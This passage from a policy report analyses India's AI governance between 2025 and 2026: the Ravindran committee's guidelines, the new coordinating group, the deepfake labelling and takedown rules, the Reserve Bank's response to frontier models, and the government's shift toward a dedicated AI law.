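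Under the committee's scheme, the developer would test before release whether the model reveals sex, block such answers and give the regulator the results. It could report them confidentially, because publishing them might show people how to misuse the model. The hospital would restrict access, log queries and have a radiologist review the output. The health authorities that enforce the Act would say whether it covers software and, if not, ask for an amendment. MeitY and the safety institute could advise on testing, but the health authorities would remain responsible for enforcement.

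Graded liability gives sensible results in simple cases. A developer that advertised sex detection would bear most of the blame, and so would a hospital whose staff bypassed a well-designed block. Graded liability helps much less if a stranger modifies a freely downloadable model and runs it at home, because the developer and the hospital may both have taken reasonable care, and the person who broke the law is hard to find.

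The voluntary parts of the scheme work least well in this case. Complaints procedures depend on someone feeling wronged, but the parents wanted the information and whoever supplied it has no reason to confess. Incident reporting has the same weakness, and a hospital that reported misuse would be disclosing a possible crime to a database meant to be free of penalties. Binding duties to test models and keep logs, backed by inspections, would work better. The committee allowed for such duties when it asked for a review of the Act. The example therefore supports its preference for amending particular laws more than its preference for starting with voluntary measures.

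### The government's defence and the critics

Members of Parliament soon asked MeitY about enforcement, including, in the Lok Sabha, whether the government had set up independent bodies to audit AI systems that process personal data. On 19 December, Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, gave the Rajya Sabha a fuller account of the Guidelines, which the Press Information Bureau published as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Prasada described a "risk-based, evidence-led and proportional" approach that left enforcement to sectoral regulators. He said the Guidelines created no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies", and that a general AI law was not required "at this stage".

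The Guidelines have no legal force, so they cannot prohibit a company from deploying anything. The headline claim that they do not "allow" unrestricted deployment is therefore misleading. Any restrictions come from other laws, and the committee had just reported that those laws had gaps.

Enforceability is also the critics' main concern. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in The Wire that it had pressed MeitY for an enforceable model based on the rights to equality, free expression and privacy, rather than one relying mainly on voluntary ethics. Sinha raised a similar objection, quoting the MeitY secretary, S. Krishnan, on the "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". Even Malhotra (2025), who credited the guidelines for their principles in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, treated their success as an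 open question.

The committee answered that AI changes quickly, Indian regulators have limited capacity and the industry is young. It argued that voluntary measures could be adjusted as risks became clearer and would supply evidence for binding rules later. This is a fair argument against writing a detailed statute too early. Krishnan added at the launch that the government would act swiftly if a law became urgently needed.

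The companies most likely to report incidents voluntarily are the careful ones, so a database with few reports might mean that AI is doing little harm or that careless firms aren't reporting. A government waiting for proof of harm could easily mistake one for the other. Freedom from penalties encourages honest reporting, as it has in aviation, but airlines also face compulsory accident investigations. The government's own explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledged in February that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it was not clear enough how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

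The committee wanted organisations that deploy AI systems to run complaints channels that were easy to find, available in several languages and reasonably quick. Someone whose bank used a model to refuse them a loan would complain to the bank, and could then go to the banking regulator. In a sector without a regulator, the person might have to go to court, and would probably need technical records that only the company holds. Prasada confirmed in his answer that the Guidelines add no appeal.

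The committee proposed a coordinating body inside government, which offers little to critics who want independent oversight. The committee did suggest giving regulators seats on that body and having the Principal Scientific Adviser, not MeitY, chair it. The government accepted neither suggestion.

### What exists by December 2026

On 13 April 2026 MeitY created the body, under a longer name, through *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a memorandum that Vaishnaw approved. Vaishnaw chairs the group, Prasada is vice-chair and the Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member. The other members are the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, four departmental secretaries (including MeitY's, the post Krishnan holds) and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The group does not include the ministries of home and external affairs,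 which the committee had suggested including, or any of the regulators. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, an opinion column for privacy professionals, Nadkarni called the omission of regulators a "notable gap".

The omission matters because the committee's approach relies on those regulators to enforce the law. They can still do so, but they have no seat in the group where ministries settle policy. The ministry whose job includes promoting AI leads that group, and the MeitY secretary chairs the expert committee (TPEC) that advises it. TPEC includes Ravindran, other academics and representatives of industry associations.

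MeitY copied most of the group's tasks from the Guidelines, including studying regulatory gaps and possible amendments. It added work on jobs, which Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces to the government's Economic Survey. The group is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", partly by whether workers could adjust. Within weeks, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework.

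The committee's action plan lists short-term to long-term tasks but doesn't give dates for those categories. The table compares the plan's main items, and the copyright work the committee left to others, with what the government is known to have done.

| Task | Planned stage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating group | Short term | Created in April 2026, with a different chair and no regulators |
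| Expert committee (TPEC) | Short term | Created in April 2026 |
| Indian framework for classifying AI risks | Short term | Still a recommendation in February 2026; no publication reported since |
| Circular listing the laws that apply to AI | Short term | Still a recommendation in February 2026; no publication reported since |
| Clear liability rules for developers and deployers | Short term | No general rules reported |
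| National incident database | Groundwork in the short term, operation in the medium term | No launch reported |
| Standards for authenticating content | Medium term | Labelling duties in force since February 2026, without a required common format |
| Copyright reform | Left to a separate panel | First working paper finished in December 2025; second overdue |
| New laws for emerging risks | Long term | Consultation paper promised but late |

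The copyright panel had expected to finish its second paper by February 2026 but still had not prepared it in October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported. The techno-legal work has produced at least one new document, a handbook on "DEPA for AI Training" that Krishnan launched on 31 October, as Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported. DEPA is an Indian system for sharing personal data through digital consent tokens, and the handbook applies it to training data. The committee had discussed this use, warning that privacy tools can reduce a model's performance and that DEPA does little to control what a model does after training.

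The committee also suggested that MeitY publish a schedule for compliance with the accountability measures within nine to twelve months, or between August and November 2026. By then Vaishnaw was calling for an AI law, which the committee had placed in the last stage of its plan.

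## From binding deepfake rules to a planned AI law, February to December 2026

On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to cover synthetic content, and the amendments took effect ten days later. Labelling, which the ministry had asked for in its 2024 advisories, became a condition of legal immunity under section 79. By June, Vaishnaw was saying that the Act behind these rules was too old for AI and that India needed a new law.

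### What the February rules cover

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered by computer to appear real, showing a person or event in a way people would probably mistake for the real thing. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* gives deepfakes and cloned voices as examples. The definition excludes AI-generated text, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so Gemini's 2024 answer about Modi would not have needed a label.

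The legal publisher SCC Online (2026) lists three exclusions. The first is good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not change the meaning. The second covers documents, slides and teaching material with illustrative content, provided they do not create a false record. The third covers tools used only to improve features such as accessibility, translation or searchability. Companies had lobbied for this clarity. In December 2025, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan said that companies had not seriously resisted labelling but wanted to know where routine enhancement ended, Business Standard reported.

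A service that offers tools for making synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from producing unlawful material, such as child abuse images, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents, and false depictions of real people or events that could deceive. The service must label other synthetic content prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask users before publication whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic uploads. A platform that knowingly allows content that breaks the rules fails in its due diligence and can lose its immunity.

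It is unclear when content needs only a label and when a service must block it. For example, a comedian might make a lifelike AI video of a minister confessing to something absurd. Few people would be deceived if the video were labeled, but anyone could crop out the label and repost it, and the unlabeled copy might count as a banned false depiction. None of the three exclusions mentions satire, so a cautious company might refuse to generate the video.

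### Removal within three hours

The amendments also shortened the deadlines for removing content and handling complaints.

| What starts the clock | New deadline | Old deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3 hours | 36 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other complaints | 7 days | 15 days |

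The shorter removal deadlines apply to all content, whether or not AI produced it, as an explainer reposted in LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) points out. An ordinary user's report cannot trigger the three-hour deadline, but a complaint of impersonation can trigger the two-hour one.

Critics fear that such deadlines leave little time for human review, so platforms will rely on automated systems that cannot reliably tell a deepfake from parody or political commentary, and will delete lawful speech (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). Users would have little chance to contest an order before the post disappeared, and small platforms would struggle with the cost.

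Krishnan answered some of these points in a February interview reposted in LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026). He said that a viral post does all its damage within 24 or 36 hours, and that most companies had complied with past removal requests within an hour or two. He said the cases in which the government blocks content amount to less than 0.1% of what platforms remove under their own rules. He defended labels as part of a "right to know" and called them "a very minor requirement" that was fairly easy to meet.

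His argument about viral posts is strong, particularly for intimate images. But the past response times show only that platforms can delete a post quickly, which is easier than deciding whether they should. When a court orders removal, a judge has already considered the case. An official's notice comes without that review, and three hours is too short for a platform to get one from a court. With a complaint of impersonation, the platform has to decide for itself whether the clip is fraud or satire. Under the rules, a platform does not lose its immunity by removing content to comply with them, but it may lose it by leaving unlawful content up, so a platform in doubt has good reason to delete. The 0.1% figure does not measure how many of the blocked posts were lawful.

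Labelling is also harder than he suggested for platforms, which have to check other people's uploads with unreliable detectors.

Companies also had little time to prepare. The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) called the ten days "an aggressive timeline". JSA (2026) describes MeitY's October 2025 draft as mainly about labels and metadata, so it gave companies less warning of the new removal deadlines. The ministry apparently hurried too. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to criminal statutes in rules that had been in force for six days.

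### Continuous labels and binding advisories

MeitY soon proposed tightening the labelling duty. The October draft would have required a label to cover at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The February rules replaced this with "prominent visibility" and did not specify how long a label had to stay on screen. On 21 April the ministry proposed a "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026).

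Two months after Krishnan had called labelling easy, DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels* reported that officials said platforms had not complied satisfactorily with the existing rule. The officials reasoned that if a five-minute video shows its label only for the first five seconds, someone who starts watching in the middle will miss it. A continuous label solves that problem but does not address fakes that nobody has identified.

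The proposal was a late addition to a package of draft amendments that MeitY had published on 30 March. The ministry extended the deadline for comments from 29 April to 7 May. The Internet Freedom Foundation complained that adding changes mid-consultation made it hard for the public to respond properly.

Another part of the package, which could matter more for AI policy, would make compliance with MeitY's advisories, guidelines and other directions part of an intermediary's due diligence. A platform that ignored an advisory could therefore lose its immunity. The foundation said this "creates a sweeping power" to issue binding instruments that are "not anchored in law". The draft would require MeitY to issue such directions in writing, state their legal basis and scope, and keep them consistent with the Act and the rules.

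The advisory of 1 March 2024 would probably have failed this test, because MeitY named no provision that allowed it to demand permission for untested models. The draft would improve on that practice. It would also remove officials' main defence in 2024, that an advisory was only advice. In August, an official told Hindustan Times that MeitY was considering bringing this part of the draft into force separately from the rest (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

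### Vaishnaw and Krishnan call for a law

Vaishnaw announced his change of position in an interview with the Press Trust of India, a news agency. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) reported the interview on 10 June. He said the government had taken some steps under the IT Act, but he saw "a requirement for a new law" because Parliament had passed the Act in 2000 and AI had greatly changed the world since then. The ministry was discussing this with industry and would try to keep citizens safe without stopping innovation.

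A good legal argument supports this remark. MeitY can amend the IT Rules by itself, but it cannot use them to change who counts as an intermediary, because the Act defines the term. In July the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots qualify as intermediaries and so enjoy immunity. Prasada replied that it depends on the service and its functions, according to Nadkarni and ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This is probably legally correct, but it gives a chatbot company little idea of its liability. Eight months earlier, the Ravindran committee had asked Parliament to settle the point.

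On 3 July, at an industry association's cybersecurity event, Krishnan went further than Vaishnaw. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes him as saying "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said he and Vaishnaw had both promised to consider regulation "when the time is right", and "it appears that the time is getting ...". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports him as saying that existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI. He gave no timetable, since officials can draft a bill but do not decide when it comes out. Nadkarni reports that on 9 July Krishnan said the ministry would consult different groups and start drafting.

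### The promised consultation paper

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would be "the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).

The paper was to focus mainly on safety. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, training for workers and the inclusion of all parts of society among the paper's other subjects. This is a wide range for one law. A law can require deepfakes to be labelled, but retraining workers mostly requires spending, and Vaishnaw did not say which subjects would lead to legal duties.

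He also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for these risks. That could mean strict liability for companies whose systems cause harm or self-regulation of the kind the Guidelines recommend, and he did not say which he meant.

Vaishnaw still wanted "a techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He said he "will request the department" to produce the paper, which suggests it was at an early stage three months after Krishnan announced that drafting would begin.

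On 23 October, at a conference held by the broadcaster NDTV, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes reports that he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. He wanted the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and said that humans should oversee AI systems and their uses. This time he promised the paper in the "coming weeks". Mathrubhumi reported in its headline that a law would come soon, although he had announced only a consultation.

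The original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models. The delay came amid international concern about AI and encryption. No new date is known.

MeitY's reason is plausible, but it does not fully justify the delay. A consultation paper does not commit the government to anything, so officials could publish it with open questions about the newest models. Advanced models will probably keep changing, so the same reason could justify another delay next year. The reason may also mean that the paper's emphasis has shifted, since Vaishnaw had talked mostly about deepfakes and harm to users in October. The government was already worried about foreign models by then. On 9 November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government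 might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign models and prefer Indian ones.

### The Reserve Bank and frontier models

The Reserve Bank of India acted on advanced models before Vaishnaw's June interview. Early that month it told banks and other firms it regulates to assess gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). Their boards had to approve the assessments, which were due by 30 June. On 5 June a deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed that the Reserve Bank had issued advisories. Nadkarni reports him saying that both the Reserve Bank and a forum of regulators were paying attention to "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On 24 June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI that lenders buy from other companies.

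These events came only days before Vaishnaw's interview, but neither he nor Krishnan is known to have named them as the cause of his change of position. EconoTimes noted in October that Vaishnaw had not said what prompted it. He had also been considering a new legal framework for cybersecurity since at least 20 February, according to News Arena's *New cybersecurity law on cards* (2026). The Reserve Bank's directive shows little more than that frontier models worried Indian regulators that month.

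If anything, the directive supports the Guidelines' original approach, because a regulator saw a new risk and set a deadline within weeks using its existing powers. The case for a new law is stronger where no such regulator exists, as with most chatbots.

### A reversal, or the step the Guidelines left open

*Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position* (Azdhan, 2026) contrasts the June interview with the government's 2023 statement that it was not considering a law. Nadkarni wrote more cautiously that the interview "seems to contradict" the earlier position and that the new provisions might end up in a revised IT Act.

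The record supports Krishnan's account that the government had been waiting for the right time. In December 2024, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that it needed "a lot of consensus", according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). Krishnan said in January 2026 that existing laws were adequate for now but that "in future we may need an Act", as quoted in LexisNexis' *AI labelling rules nearing finalisation, says IT Secretary S. Krishnan*. The Guidelines rejected a separate law only "at this stage".

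In March 2026, *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), an article in the government magazine New India Samachar, said it was "necessary to enact laws" against AI's risks. Its examples included the IT Act and the criminal code, which India already had, so the article is weaker evidence of a planned AI law than that phrase suggests.

Still, the government quickly changed its view of whether India needed an AI law. In December 2025, Krishnan considered a standalone law unlikely (Singh, 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*), and Prasada told Parliament that none was required. Less than six months later, Vaishnaw said that one was required. He cited the age of the IT Act, but that cannot explain the timing, because the Act was just as outdated in December. Krishnan's reference to new threats could explain it, but he did not say which threats existing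 law had failed to handle.

Meanwhile, courts continued to apply existing law to AI. In July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, finding at this early stage that the fair-dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's work for training. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about the minister Nitin Gadkari. Nadkarni, who reports both cases, notes that the Bombay court also asked why victims had to go to court when material was clearly abusive. Existing law applied to these disputes, but using it was slow and expensive for victims.

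The government has not reported finishing the work on risks, incidents and liability that the Ravindran committee said should come before new laws. It is therefore planning a law that the Guidelines allowed for, but without the evidence that was supposed to justify it. This is closer to a change of mind than Krishnan's phrase suggests. A good consultation could supply some of the missing evidence, which is another reason the delay matters.

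The "techno-legal" idea lasted because it left open whether India needed a new law. In October 2026, Vaishnaw repeated his 2025 argument against relying on a law alone almost word for word, but this time he also promised a paper to base regulation on.
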